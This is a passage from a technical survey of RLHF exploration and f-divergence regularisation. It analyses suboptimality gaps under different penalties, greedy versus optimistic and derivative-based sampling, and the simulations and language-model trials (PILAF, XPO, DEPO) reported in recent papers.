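| Jensen–Shannon | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $u(1+u)$ | Strongly raised answers, as with forward KL, though less so |
| Reverse plus forward KL | $u\log u-\log u$ | $u^2/(1+u)$ | The policy's own answers, but even fewer of those it has nearly dropped |

The same path from the true reward to the estimate that gave the exact gap for KL works for any of these penalties. Let $L(x)$ be the total slope, the average of $h'$ over reference answers. Then

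$$J_f(\pi^*)-J_f(\hat\pi)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\int_0^1 s\,L_s(x)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi'_s}(\Delta)\,ds,$$

where the subscript $s$ marks a point on the path. For reverse KL, $L=1$ and $\pi'_s=\pi_s$, which gives the earlier formula. For other penalties, the variance is under the sampling policy instead of the policy itself. This is the best argument for $\pi'$, since it describes where errors in the reward cost value.

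The next table uses the three answers A, B and C from earlier, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, a uniform reference policy and η = 5. The last two columns give the gap caused by a small error ε in one answer's reward.

| Penalty | Optimal policy for A, B, C | Sampling policy for A, B, C | Gap from error on A | Gap from error on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 72.7%, 26.8%, 0.5% | 72.7%, 26.8%, 0.5% | $0.50\,\varepsilon^2$ | $0.012\,\varepsilon^2$ |
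| Forward KL | 71.2%, 22.7%, 6.1% | 90.2%, 9.2%, 0.7% | $0.37\,\varepsilon^2$ | $0.028\,\varepsilon^2$ |
| Chi-squared mixed KL | 53.1%, 40.8%, 6.0% | 43.8%, 40.9%, 15.3% | $0.18\,\varepsilon^2$ | $0.094\,\varepsilon^2$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 87.7%, 12.1%, 0.2% | 95.0%, 4.9%, 0.05% | $0.40\,\varepsilon^2$ | $0.004\,\varepsilon^2$ |

Under the chi-squared mix, an error about the best answer harms the policy less than half as much as it does under reverse KL, but an error about the worst answer harms it almost eight times as much. The learner should therefore use more comparisons on bad answers under this penalty.

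### Rare answers that the estimate overrates

The slopes differ most for answers that the policy makes far more likely than the reference policy does. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that penalties with a strongly convex $f$, meaning that $f''$ never falls below some positive α, more strongly discourage answers outside the reference policy's coverage. The chi-squared mix has α = 2, so its slope never exceeds 1/2. The slope for reverse KL has no upper limit, because $f''(u)=1/u$ approaches zero as $u$ grows.

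In the earlier example, the reference policy gives an overrated bad answer one time in a million. At β = 0.02, the gap is 0.78 under reverse KL and 0.000009 under the chi-squared mix, where the learned policy gives the bad answer about 12 times in a million.

A strongly convex penalty also removes the problem of needing accuracy under an unknown policy. Since the slope is at most 1/α, the exact formula gives

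$$J_f(\pi^*)-J_f(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\Delta)\big].$$

The right-hand side involves only reference answers and has no exponential factor. A learner could compare only pairs from the reference policy and still have a gap that shrinks like $\eta/n$. For reverse KL, the corresponding bound contains $e^{\eta}$. Exploration can still reduce the gap under a strongly convex penalty, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

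Forward KL, by contrast, hardly penalises a policy for adding an answer that the reference policy almost never gives, because it averages over the reference policy's answers. In the one-in-a-million example, the policy learned under forward KL gives the overrated answer half the time at β = 0.25, whereas under reverse KL β must fall to about 0.036 before this happens. At β = 0.2, the learned policy gives that answer 60% of the time under forward KL, with a gap of 0.48, and about 12 times in a million under reverse KL.

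*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. The reference policy always gives an answer with reward 0 and never gives a second answer with reward 1. If β is below 1, the best policy under forward KL gives the second answer with probability $1-\beta$, although comparisons or scores for reference answers can't show that the second answer has a higher reward.

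### Optimism with a general penalty

Wu and colleagues' optimistic algorithm works as it does for KL, except that the formula for the best policy changes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret over $T$ rounds is

$$O\big(\eta\,C\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big),\qquad C=\max\frac{h'}{h}.$$

$N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is the eluder dimension. The maximum is over all prompts, answers, and weighted averages of the candidates. For linear rewards, $d$ contributes a further factor of $\log T$.

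The constant $C$ comes from a shortcut in the proof, which replaces $h'$ with its upper bound $C\,h$. The harm from an error depends on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,h'$, but the learner samples from its policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,h$. The replacement turns an average over sensitive answers into an average over the policy's answers, so the proof can then use the same monotonicity argument as for KL.

For reverse KL, $h'$ equals $h$, so $C=1$. For forward KL, $h'/h=u$, so $C$ is the largest probability ratio that any candidate reward function produces. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.02, the candidate that overrates the rare answer produces a ratio of about 960,000. This makes the regret bound almost a million times larger than for reverse KL, though it still grows logarithmically with $T$.

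### Learning with forward KL from a fixed dataset

Zhao and colleagues avoid this worst case over candidates in the offline setting. Their learner receives noisy numerical scores for answers from the reference policy. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from its estimate, so that with high probability the estimate $\hat r$ never exceeds the true reward. This pessimism is the opposite of an exploration bonus. For each prompt, the gap is then at most

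$$2\eta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\big(r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big)^2.$$

The only trained policy in this expression is the optimal one, so the data need to cover only the optimal policy's answers. Reaching a target gap $g$ requires on the order of $\eta\,C^*D^2_*\log N/g$ scores, up to logarithms. Here $C^*$ is the optimal policy's largest probability ratio to the reference policy, and $D^2_*$ measures how much larger the squared error can be on the optimal policy's answers than on reference answers. The best previous result for forward KL grew like $1/g^2$. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for unrelated answers and small enough $g$, any method needs at least on the order of $\eta/g$ scores for each prompt-answer pair. When the penalty is weak relative to the target gap, the rate returns to $1/g^2$, as with reverse KL.

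In the one-in-a-million example, $C^*$ is about 1 because the optimal policy does not favour the rare answer. A pessimistic learner that has never seen the answer assumes it is bad, which is correct in this case. An optimistic learner has to try it, and the constant in its regret bound accounts for the regret that overrating the answer could cause. If the rare answer really had a reward of 1, $C^*$ would also be about 960,000, and pessimism would lose this advantage.

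The offline proof doesn't carry over to optimism. It bounds each answer's contribution by $z-\log(1+z)$, where $z$ is proportional to $r^*-\hat r$. If the estimate is too low, $z$ is positive and the bound is at most $z^2/2$. If the estimate is too high, $z$ is negative and the bound grows without limit as $z$ approaches $-1$. Zhao and colleagues say that extending their method to online optimism isn't straightforward without accepting a factor of one over the smallest reference probability. Wu and colleagues' constant can be that large, so the two results are compatible.

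The monotonicity argument also cannot simply use the exact formula in place of the shortcut with $C$. With reverse KL, a pessimistic estimate makes the bound on the gap largest at the optimal policy. Zhao and colleagues show that with forward KL, the corresponding expression can apparently rise or fall along the path even if the estimate is pessimistic everywhere.

### Sampling by slope

Wu and colleagues' derivative-based algorithm replaces the costly search for the optimistic bonus with three sampling policies. One is $\pi'$, and the other two tilt it towards high or low estimated reward:

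$$\pi^+\propto\pi'\,e^{\hat r},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi'\,e^{-\hat r}.$$

The procedure follows T-PILAF, with $\pi'$ in place of the current policy. Let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the averages of $e^{\hat r}$ and $e^{-\hat r}$ under $\pi'$. With probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, the learner draws one answer from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. Otherwise, it draws both from $\pi'$. When it refits the reward, it weights each comparison in proportion to $L(x)\,(1+Z^+Z^-)$.

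For reverse KL, $\pi'$ is the current policy and $L=1$, so the algorithm is T-PILAF. As before, the tilts offset the slope of the sigmoid. The new factor $L(x)$ gives more weight to prompts where the policy is more sensitive overall. With both, the information from the comparisons aligns with the curvature of $J_f$ near the true reward. This curvature is η times the average over prompts of the product of $L(x)$ and the covariance of the reward gradients under $\pi'$. As we saw in the two-parameter calculation, this alignment doesn't minimise the expected gap.

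The guarantee for this algorithm is an asymptotic one. For $k$ reward parameters and any fixed $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;P\left(J_f(\pi^*)-J_f(\hat\pi)\ge C_0\,\frac{k(1+\varepsilon)}{T}\right)\le\exp\left(-\frac{k}{2}\big(\varepsilon-\log(1+\varepsilon)\big)\right).$$

The exponential is an upper bound on the probability of failure. Wu and colleagues describe it as the probability of success, which should be at least one minus this value. With 25 parameters and ε = 1, the probability that the gap exceeds $50\,C_0/T$ is at most about 2% in the limit. The theorem doesn't bound regret or give the number of comparisons needed before this approximation is accurate, whereas the optimistic algorithm's bound holds at every $T$.

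The constant $C_0$ is $2\eta K M\max_x L(x)(1+Z^+Z^-)$. $K$ limits how far the estimated slopes of the sigmoid can exceed the true ones, and $M$ is the largest total slope $L$ that any weighted average of the candidate reward functions can produce. $L$ is at most $M$ and both depend on $f$, so the choice of $f$ affects the bound twice. The inequalities in the proof give $\tfrac12\eta K\max_x L(x)(1+Z^+Z^-)$, which includes this effect only once. For reverse KL, this second constant matches the one in the appendix of the PILAF paper.

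Wu and colleagues suggest sampling from a language model one token at a time. An answer's probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, but for the chi-squared mix, the slope $u/(1+2u)$ doesn't factor by token. This method would therefore sample from a different distribution than the one in the theorem.

### A small slope can be a mistake

The slope measures how much an error in the estimated reward would matter, not how large the error is likely to be. Wu and colleagues interpret the slope as a form of uncertainty, but unlike the bonus in the optimistic algorithm, it doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. An answer that people have compared a million times has the same slope as an untested answer with the same estimated reward and the same λ.

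The policy's sensitivity is also the slope at the estimated reward, which may be wrong. Take two answers, A and B, that the reference policy gives equally often. Their true rewards are 1 and 0.8, but the learner estimates 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The table shows how often the learner would give or sample A at η = 50.

| Penalty | Learned policy gives A | Sampling policy $\pi'$ gives A |
|---|---|---|
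| Reverse KL | Once in 3.3 million | Once in 3.3 million |
| Forward KL | Once in 31 | Once in 900 |
| Chi-squared mixed KL | Once in 60,000 | Once in 12,000 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Once in 10 million | Once in 29 million |

Under forward KL, a learner that samples by slope explores much less than one that samples from its own policy. If the estimate were almost correct, errors about A would be nearly harmless, as the slope implies. Here, the error in A's reward is 0.5, which causes a gap of 0.19.

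Wu and colleagues give this danger as the reason for the two tilted policies. They argue that if an early mistake makes the slope nearly zero, the learner should directly explore answers with high and low estimated rewards. But the tilts are too weak for that, because with rewards between 0 and 1 they change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. In this example, under reverse KL, $\pi^-$ gives A once in 2.4 million samples instead of once in 3.3 million. So the tilts mainly serve to offset the sigmoid, which matters little over such a narrow range of rewards.

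The derivative-based sampler also doesn't help a learner that starts with equal estimates for all answers. Every ratio $u$ is then 1 and every slope is the same, so $\pi'$ and both tilted policies equal the reference policy for any $f$. A rare good answer therefore takes as long to appear as it does under greedy sampling.

### Constants and gaps under different penalties

Wu and colleagues compare $C$ and $M$ across penalties and conclude that their bounds are tighter for the chi-squared mix and for reverse plus forward KL than for reverse KL alone. However, both constants depend on the scale of $f$. Doubling the reverse KL penalty to $2u\log u$ halves the slope, so $C$ and $M$ fall from 1 to 1/2. Doubling $f$ has the same effect on the objective as doubling the penalty strength β, so the smaller constants reflect only a stronger penalty.

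One way to put the penalties on the same scale is to divide each $f$ by $f''(1)$, so that they all penalise small departures from the reference policy equally. The chi-squared mix has $f''(1)=3$ and reverse KL has $f''(1)=1$, so without this rescaling the mix penalises small departures three times as strongly at the same β.

| Penalty | $C$ as published | $M$ as published | $C$ on equal scale | $M$ on equal scale |
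|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | Largest $u$ | At least 1 | Largest $u$ | At least 1 |
| Chi-squared mixed KL | Below 1 | At most 1/3 | Between 1 and 3 | At most 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | At least 2 | At least 2 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Reverse plus forward KL | Below 1 | Between 1/2 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 2 |

Wu and colleagues don't calculate the figures for Jensen–Shannon or the numerical limits on $M$ for the two mixtures, so these are derived here from the slopes above. On an equal scale, reverse plus forward KL has no advantage over reverse KL in either constant. The chi-squared mix keeps its advantage only in $M$, which is consistent with the limit on its slope for strongly raised answers.

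Even on the original scale, the chi-squared mix sometimes barely reduces $C$. If nearly all answers have a reward of 1 and a rare one has a reward of 0, $C$ is 0.92 at β = 0.2 and indistinguishable from 1 at β = 0.02. Both constants are worst cases, so a penalty with a larger constant can still give a smaller gap on a particular problem. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon have larger constants than reverse KL, but in the three-answer example a small error about A causes a smaller gap under either of them than under reverse KL.

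Rescaling can't make suboptimality gaps comparable across penalties, because each penalty defines its own objective and each gap is measured from the best value of that objective. In the three-answer example, the optimal policies at η = 5 all have a gap of zero under their own objectives, but their average true rewards are 0.97 for Jensen–Shannon, 0.94 for reverse KL, 0.89 for forward KL and 0.86 for the chi-squared mix. Wu and colleagues' simulations also compare gaps across penalties, so a smaller gap there doesn't establish that the policy is better. A common measure, such as true reward at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, would make the comparison meaningful.

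A penalty that makes learning easier can be a good choice. Wu and colleagues cite work in which the chi-squared mix reduced over-optimisation, where training exploits errors in the reward model. But the property that protects against overrated rare answers also limits how often the policy gives rare answers that are truly better. Suppose the one-in-a-million answer has a true reward of 1 and all others have 0.5. With a perfect reward estimate and β = 0.02, the optimal policy under reverse KL gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time and has an average reward of almost 1. The optimal policy under the chi-squared mix gives it 12 times in a million and has an average reward of 0.500006, even though its gap is zero.

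## Experiments in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward function and uses a computer to generate the choices that people would make under it. The experimenter can then calculate both the reward error and the suboptimality gap exactly. With human judges, nobody knows the true reward, so experiments usually score the final policy with a second reward model, whose errors are hard to tell apart from the policy's.

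Measuring both quantities is useful because they can rank strategies in opposite orders. In the earlier three-answer example with η = 5, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table compares two ways of dividing $n$ comparisons among the three pairs. The reward error is the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference, averaged equally over the pairs.

| Division of the comparisons | Reward error | Expected gap |
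|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $9.2/n$ | $4.29/n$ |
| 83% on A with B, the rest on pairs with C | $21.5/n$ | $2.64/n$ |

Equal shares give almost the smallest possible reward error. The other division more than doubles that error but reduces the gap by 38%, because most of the extra error concerns C, which the policy hardly ever gives. Testing only the reward model would therefore lead a researcher to choose equal shares, even though they leave a larger gap.

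The bandit simulations in this literature report regret or the suboptimality gap but not the reward error, even though the true reward is known. So when a strategy does well, we can't tell whether it estimated the reward more accurately or made its errors where they had little effect on the policy.

### Ten answers and 25 weights

In their 2026 paper on f-divergences, Wu and colleagues represent each prompt $x$ and each answer $a$ by five numbers. The reward is $x^\top Wa$, where $W$ is a five-by-five matrix, so the learner has 25 weights to estimate. They draw all the numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The ten answers stay fixed, but the prompt is new each round. They run the experiment five times.

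Wu and colleagues compare four strategies: optimistic, derivative-based, greedy and uniform sampling. They test each under two penalties, the chi-squared mix and reverse plus forward KL. Derivative-based sampling does better than optimistic sampling, and both converge well. They call greedy sampling competitive and attribute this to the randomness of its policy. They don't comment on how uniform sampling, the simplest baseline, performed.

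The size of these differences is harder to establish. Wu and colleagues plot the results without listing any values, and they don't give η in their description of the experiment. With only five runs, the averages of two strategies that vary equally from run to run must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level.

The problem is also easier than you would expect from its 25 dimensions. Since every number is positive, an answer with large entries gets a high reward on almost any prompt. Averaged over random draws, about 92% of the variance in reward between answers comes from differences in their average reward across prompts, so a learner that ignored the prompt and ranked the ten answers once would do fairly well. The answers also share their features, so the learner learns something about the other eight from comparing any two, whereas in the constructed failures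 it learned nothing about A from comparing B with C.

The scale of the rewards is unclear. Wu and colleagues define rewards between 0 and 1, but their formula gives an average reward of about 3.1. If their code uses the formula as written, the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.87, and the theorems do not cover the experiment. If the code divides by the largest possible value, 25, the standard deviation is only 0.035. A person would then pick the better of two typical answers about 51% of the time, and there would be very little to gain from learning.

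### How closely the simulated algorithms follow the theory

The simulated optimistic learner is much less optimistic than the theorem requires. Wu and colleagues multiply the uncertainty by 0.1, whereas the theorem's multiplier would be about 16 with a million candidate reward functions, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05. If the rewards follow the formula as written and λ = 1, the simulated bonus starts at about 0.1, while the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.87. The optimistic learner would then behave almost like the greedy one, so their similar results are unsurprising. The small bonus may well be sensible, since a bonus of the theoretical size would outweigh the estimated rewards for a long time, but it means the simulation provides little evidence about the algorithm in the proof.

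The bonus can also raise the optimistic algorithm's measured regret. That regret is calculated for a policy that includes the bonus, whereas the greedy and derivative-based policies have none. An optimistic learner could collect better data and still show higher regret because the bonus favors uncertain answers. To compare the data alone, one would fit a reward to each strategy's comparisons and compute the policy for that reward without any bonus.

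The reason derivative-based sampling did well is also unclear. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the learned policy makes the first five times as likely and leaves the second unchanged, so it favours the first by 5 to 1. Under the chi-squared mix, the derivative-based sampling policy favours the first answer by only 1.4 to 1, which spreads the comparisons more evenly. Under reverse plus forward KL, it favours the first answer by 8.3 to 1, which concentrates them. If the method works under both penalties, spreading the comparisons can't fully explain its success.

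The derivative-based algorithm also draws some pairs from tilted policies and weights the comparisons differently when it fits the reward. Replacing only its derivative-based policy with the learned policy would show whether the sensitivity to errors contributes anything.

Wu and colleagues also compare penalties and find smaller gaps under the two mixtures than under reverse KL. They take this as support for the smaller constants in their bounds. But a learner that learned nothing could produce the same ranking. If the penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, the reference policy's own gap is about

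$$\frac{\eta}{2f''(1)}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r^*)\big].$$

$f''(1)$ is 1 for reverse KL, 2 for reverse plus forward KL and 3 for the chi-squared mix. At the same η, the untrained policy therefore starts with half the reverse-KL gap under reverse plus forward KL, and a third of it under the chi-squared mix. The gaps caused by small reward errors are smaller by the same factors. Dividing each $f$ by $f''(1)$, as in the earlier comparison of constants, would largely remove this initial advantage.

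### Greedy sampling as the penalty weakens

Two other simulations compare greedy sampling with optimism under reverse KL, and only one of them varies the penalty enough to test the theory.

| Simulation | Answers | Feedback | η | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | Comparisons | 1, and for greedy sampling alone also 2 and 3 | 5 | Similar convergence, slightly higher regret for greedy sampling |
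| *When Greedy Sampling Explores* | 3 | Numerical scores | Ten values from 0.5 to 2,000 | 10 | Greedy sampling better at small and moderate η, optimism better at large η |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Comparisons | Not stated | 5 | Derivative-based sampling better than optimism, greedy sampling competitive |

The 2025 simulation uses the same kind of reward as the 2026 one, with a bonus three to five times larger. Wu and colleagues attribute greedy sampling's slightly higher regret to the worse constant in its bound. That explanation is weak because a larger upper bound doesn't imply larger regret. Five runs are also too few to establish such a small difference.

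They also test the general preference model, in which rewards need not exist. The exact method for choosing an uncertain second answer required too much computation, so they draw one or three candidates from the greedy policy and use the best. With one candidate, this is greedy sampling with the second answer drawn from the current policy instead of the reference policy. With three, the learner favours answers that seem good, whether or not they are uncertain. The results were similar, so the source of the second answer mattered little in this problem, but neither version tests optimism as the proofs define it.

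The penalties are also far too strong for large errors to occur. At η = 1, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the untrained reference policy has a gap of at most 0.12, and the two-answer failure of online DPO requires η above about 11. The second answer in each comparison comes from the reference policy, so if that policy is uniform over six answers, each answer is the opponent about once in six rounds. A greedy learner therefore keeps getting comparisons that include the good answers, however large η is.

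*When Greedy Sampling Explores* reports the only one of these simulations known to reach realistic penalties. The simulation has three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, and each run lasts 5,000 rounds. The values of η include 30 and 100, which lie on either side of the value corresponding to β = 0.02. Greedy sampling has substantially lower regret than the optimistic algorithm at small and moderate η, but eventually falls behind as η grows. The paper plots this crossover but doesn't state the η at which it occurs.

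A rough calculation shows where to expect the crossover. If the reference policy is uniform and the learner rates an answer $d$ below the best one, the Gibbs policy gives that answer about $e^{-\eta d}$ times as often. Over 5,000 rounds, the learner will probably sample it only if $\eta d$ is below about $\log 5{,}000\approx8.5$. If the learner underrates an answer enough to place it 0.1 below the best, it will therefore almost never sample that answer once η reaches about 85. For an answer rated 0.5 below, the threshold is about η = 17. Longer training raises these values slightly. The crossover therefore depends on the reward differences, the number of rounds and the penalty.

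The regret bounds cross at a much smaller η. With nine combinations of prompt and answer and λ = 1, the eluder dimension over 5,000 rounds is at most about 62, so the greedy bound is smaller than the optimistic one only for η below about 1. If "moderate" includes values such as 3 or 10, greedy sampling did better than a comparison of the bounds suggests. This fits the earlier point that the exponential factor in the greedy bound comes from rare answers, which a problem with three answers may not have.

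The simulation supports the general claim that a weak penalty can stop a greedy learner from exploring. It doesn't show that the same happens with comparisons, because each round uses only one answer, drawn from the learner's own policy. The greedy algorithm for comparisons in the same paper draws the second answer from the reference policy, so all three answers would keep appearing at η = 2,000. A greedy learner that drew both answers from its current policy would be more likely to stop exploring.

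The most useful missing test would combine a weak penalty, such as β = 0.02, with a reference policy that rarely gives the best answer, say once in 1,000 samples. The experimenter could measure how long each strategy takes to find that answer, then add features that the best answer shares with common ones to measure how much generalisation reduces that time.

### Earlier evidence from control tasks

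Researchers training simulated robots and vehicles encountered the difference between reward error and policy error before it became a topic in work on language models. In these tasks, a policy chooses a long series of actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. A programmed reward function can replace the human expert, so the experimenter can measure the final policy's true return.

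Lindner and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, select queries according to what they reveal about the choice between good policies. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. It finds policies that would be best under some plausible reward function.
2. It picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain.
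3. It asks the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about that difference.

Suppose two routes each pass through five places and share four of them, and the learner is equally uncertain about the reward at each of the six places. If the goal is to estimate the reward accurately everywhere, two thirds of the learner's queries will be about the four shared places, although their rewards can't affect which route is better. Lindner and colleagues' method queries only the two places where the routes differ.

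In experiments, the method reached similar or better policies with significantly fewer queries than earlier methods, which aimed to reduce error in the learned reward. It also works with different kinds of feedback, such as scores for single states or comparisons between whole sequences of actions. Its main weakness is the first step, which selects a set of plausible best policies. If that set omits the policy that is actually best, the method doesn't choose queries to evaluate it.

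Hu and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many methods search a store of past behaviour for the queries on which the reward model is most uncertain. Much of that behaviour dates from early training and is no longer what the current policy would produce, so the answers improve the reward model overall but do little for the policy. Hu and colleagues instead ask about recent behaviour and give recent experience more weight in policy training. They report that the policy then needs less feedback.

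Lindner and colleagues' method can query behaviour that the current policy never shows, as long as some plausible reward would make that behaviour optimal. The other remedy, querying only recent behaviour, takes much less computation, but it resembles greedy sampling and can fail in the same way. For example, if the robot has never tried the best way to open a door, its recent behaviour contains no evidence about it.

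The trace criterion and T-PILAF later applied this principle to language models. The gains in control tasks are a good reason to try policy weighting with language models, but they don't guarantee that it will help, as the weak result for Target-info showed.

### An accurate reward can train the policy slowly

Everything so far assumes that the learner computes the best policy for its estimated reward. This is possible in the bandit simulations because they have at most ten answers. A language model is trained with a limited number of gradient steps, which are much less effective for some reward functions than for others.

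Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the variance of the reward under the current policy limits the speed of training. The reason is easiest to see for a policy with one adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ per answer and probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Leaving out the penalty, the gradient of the average estimated reward is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]=\pi(y)\big(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big).$$

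The squared length of this gradient is at most $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\hat r)$. The gradient is therefore small when the policy's usual answers all have nearly the same estimated reward, even if the reward model correctly rates a rare answer far above them.

As a result, a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than an inaccurate one after the same amount of training. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 49.5% and 49.5% for them. The table shows continuous gradient ascent for ten units of time at a learning rate of 1.

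| Estimated rewards of A, B, C | True average reward at the start | After ten units | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0 (exact) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

The second reward model wrongly ranks B above A, but it separates B from C much more sharply, so the policy quickly stops giving C, the worst answer. The exact model leads to a far better policy, but only if training continues long enough for A to become common.

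Razin and colleagues report experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters that agree with the theory. They also show that the same reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy gives. Therefore, no measure of the reward model alone can predict how well training will go.

This optimisation effect is separate from the statistical effect of having too few comparisons, or the wrong ones. If training stops at a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{stop}}$, its gap splits into

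$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{stop}})=\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat r})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{\hat r})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{stop}})\big],$$

where $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the best policy for the estimated reward. The first bracket contains the statistical effect, which better comparisons can reduce. The second contains the effect of incomplete training, which would remain even if the estimate were perfect. In a simulation with a known reward and few answers, an experimenter can calculate both. An experiment that compares exploration strategies after a fixed number of gradient steps measures only their sum, so a strategy could win because its reward estimates happen to have a higher variance.

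The second bracket can also be negative. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, the best policy for the faulty estimate has a gap of 0.78 at β = 0.02. Gradient training from the reference policy hardly changes the policy at first, because the overrated answer is too rare to contribute much to the gradient. If training stops at that point, the gap is close to zero. But stopping then would also leave the probability of an equally rare answer almost unchanged, even if that answer really was better.

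## Experiments with language models

Testing one exploration strategy on a language model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which would be very expensive to collect from people. So in the main trials, another model picks the better answer in each pair. The experimenter can treat that model's judgements as the truth, much as in a bandit simulation, but can't compute the best policy because there are too many possible answers.

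Each trial below compares a new method with online DPO that draws both answers from the current policy and has no bonus.

| Trial | Base model | Source of labels | Measure | Online DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILAF, new answers in each iteration | Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork reward model | Regularised value $J$ | −13.68 | −12.30 |
| PILAF, new answers at every step | Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork reward model | Regularised value $J$ | −7.11 | −6.42 |
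| XPO | Llama-3-8B | Pairwise preference model | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B | GRM reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| DEPO | Llama-3-8B | GRM reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 41.6% |
| DEPO on programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Test cases | Medium problems solved at the first attempt | 14.5% | 18.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 estimates how often a large language model judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed competitor's, correcting for answer length. Every new method beats its baseline. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* reports that exploration also helped in the trials of VPO and SELM.

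### Policy error in the PILAF trial

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then collected comparisons on the dataset's 161,000 training prompts, with β = 0.1. They used the Skywork model to label each pair and to score the final policies on about 8,550 test prompts. PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling when the policy equals the reference policy, so they trained one policy for an iteration and started every method from it.

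If the Skywork score counts as the true reward, this trial measures relative policy error directly. The value of the best policy is unknown, but it is the same for every method, so the difference in $J$ between two methods is the difference between their suboptimality gaps. The table covers three settings. In the third, new answers again arrive at every step, but training starts from a policy that has overfitted a fixed dataset.

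| Source of the two answers | Iterative: reward | Iterative: $J$ | Every step: reward | Every step: $J$ | Overfitted start: reward | Overfitted start: $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy for both | −10.16 | −13.68 | −4.96 | −7.11 | −3.95 | −7.93 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | −13.37 | −5.54 | −6.77 | −4.49 | −7.28 |
| Current and reference policy, with XPO's bonus | −10.51 | −12.80 | −6.42 | −8.07 | −6.00 | −7.82 |
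| PILAF | −9.80 | −12.30 | −4.88 | −6.42 | −3.54 | −6.19 |

PILAF has the highest reward and the smallest gap in all three settings. The other methods change places depending on the measure. With new answers at every step, choosing the best and worst of eight gives a lower reward than ordinary sampling but a smaller gap, because the policy stays closer to the reference policy. (The value of −8.07 follows from the published reward and KL divergence. The paper prints −8.96, which doesn't match them, but the ranking is the same.)

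The tables give one figure per method, with no spread between runs. PILAF ended with a slightly higher $J$ from the overfitted start (−6.19) than from the ordinary one (−6.42). The overfitted policy may have learned something useful from its fixed dataset. But chance could also produce a difference of that size, and PILAF's lead of 0.35 over best-of-eight in the second setting is not much larger.

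Collecting new answers more often seems to matter more than the sampling rule. With ordinary sampling, $J$ is −13.68 when the learner collects one large batch per iteration and −7.11 when it collects new answers at every step. This difference of 6.57 is almost five times PILAF's advantage in the iterative setting. However, the two settings also use different sampling temperatures and possibly different numbers of labels, so how often answers are collected may not explain all of the difference.

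### The 40% saving

Feng and colleagues report that PILAF reduces annotation and computation by over 40% in the iterative setting. They base this estimate on the training curve, where PILAF reaches the other methods' final rewards about halfway through.

PILAF's saving in annotation is doubtful. In iterative DPO, the Skywork model labels the whole batch before training on it begins. The training settings specify two epochs, or passes through the data. If both use the same batch, training has used every label once by the halfway point, so stopping there saves training time but no labels. Showing a saving in annotation would require giving PILAF 40% fewer comparisons from the start.

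PILAF's computational saving is also smaller when generation is included. Each PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate, so generating 60% as many pairs takes 90% of the original generation computation. The training steps would take 40% less computation, so the total saving depends on how much of the original computation went to generation.

The answers in this trial also come from a narrower distribution than the theory assumes. At each step, the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a discarded token can't appear, though it could under a Gibbs policy. In the iterative setting, the sampling temperature of 0.7 also sharpens the distribution considerably by multiplying all token scores by 1.43, whereas PILAF's tilt at β = 0.1 only multiplies the current model's scores by 1.1 or 0.9 and adjusts for the reference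 model.

### How large the bonuses are in practice

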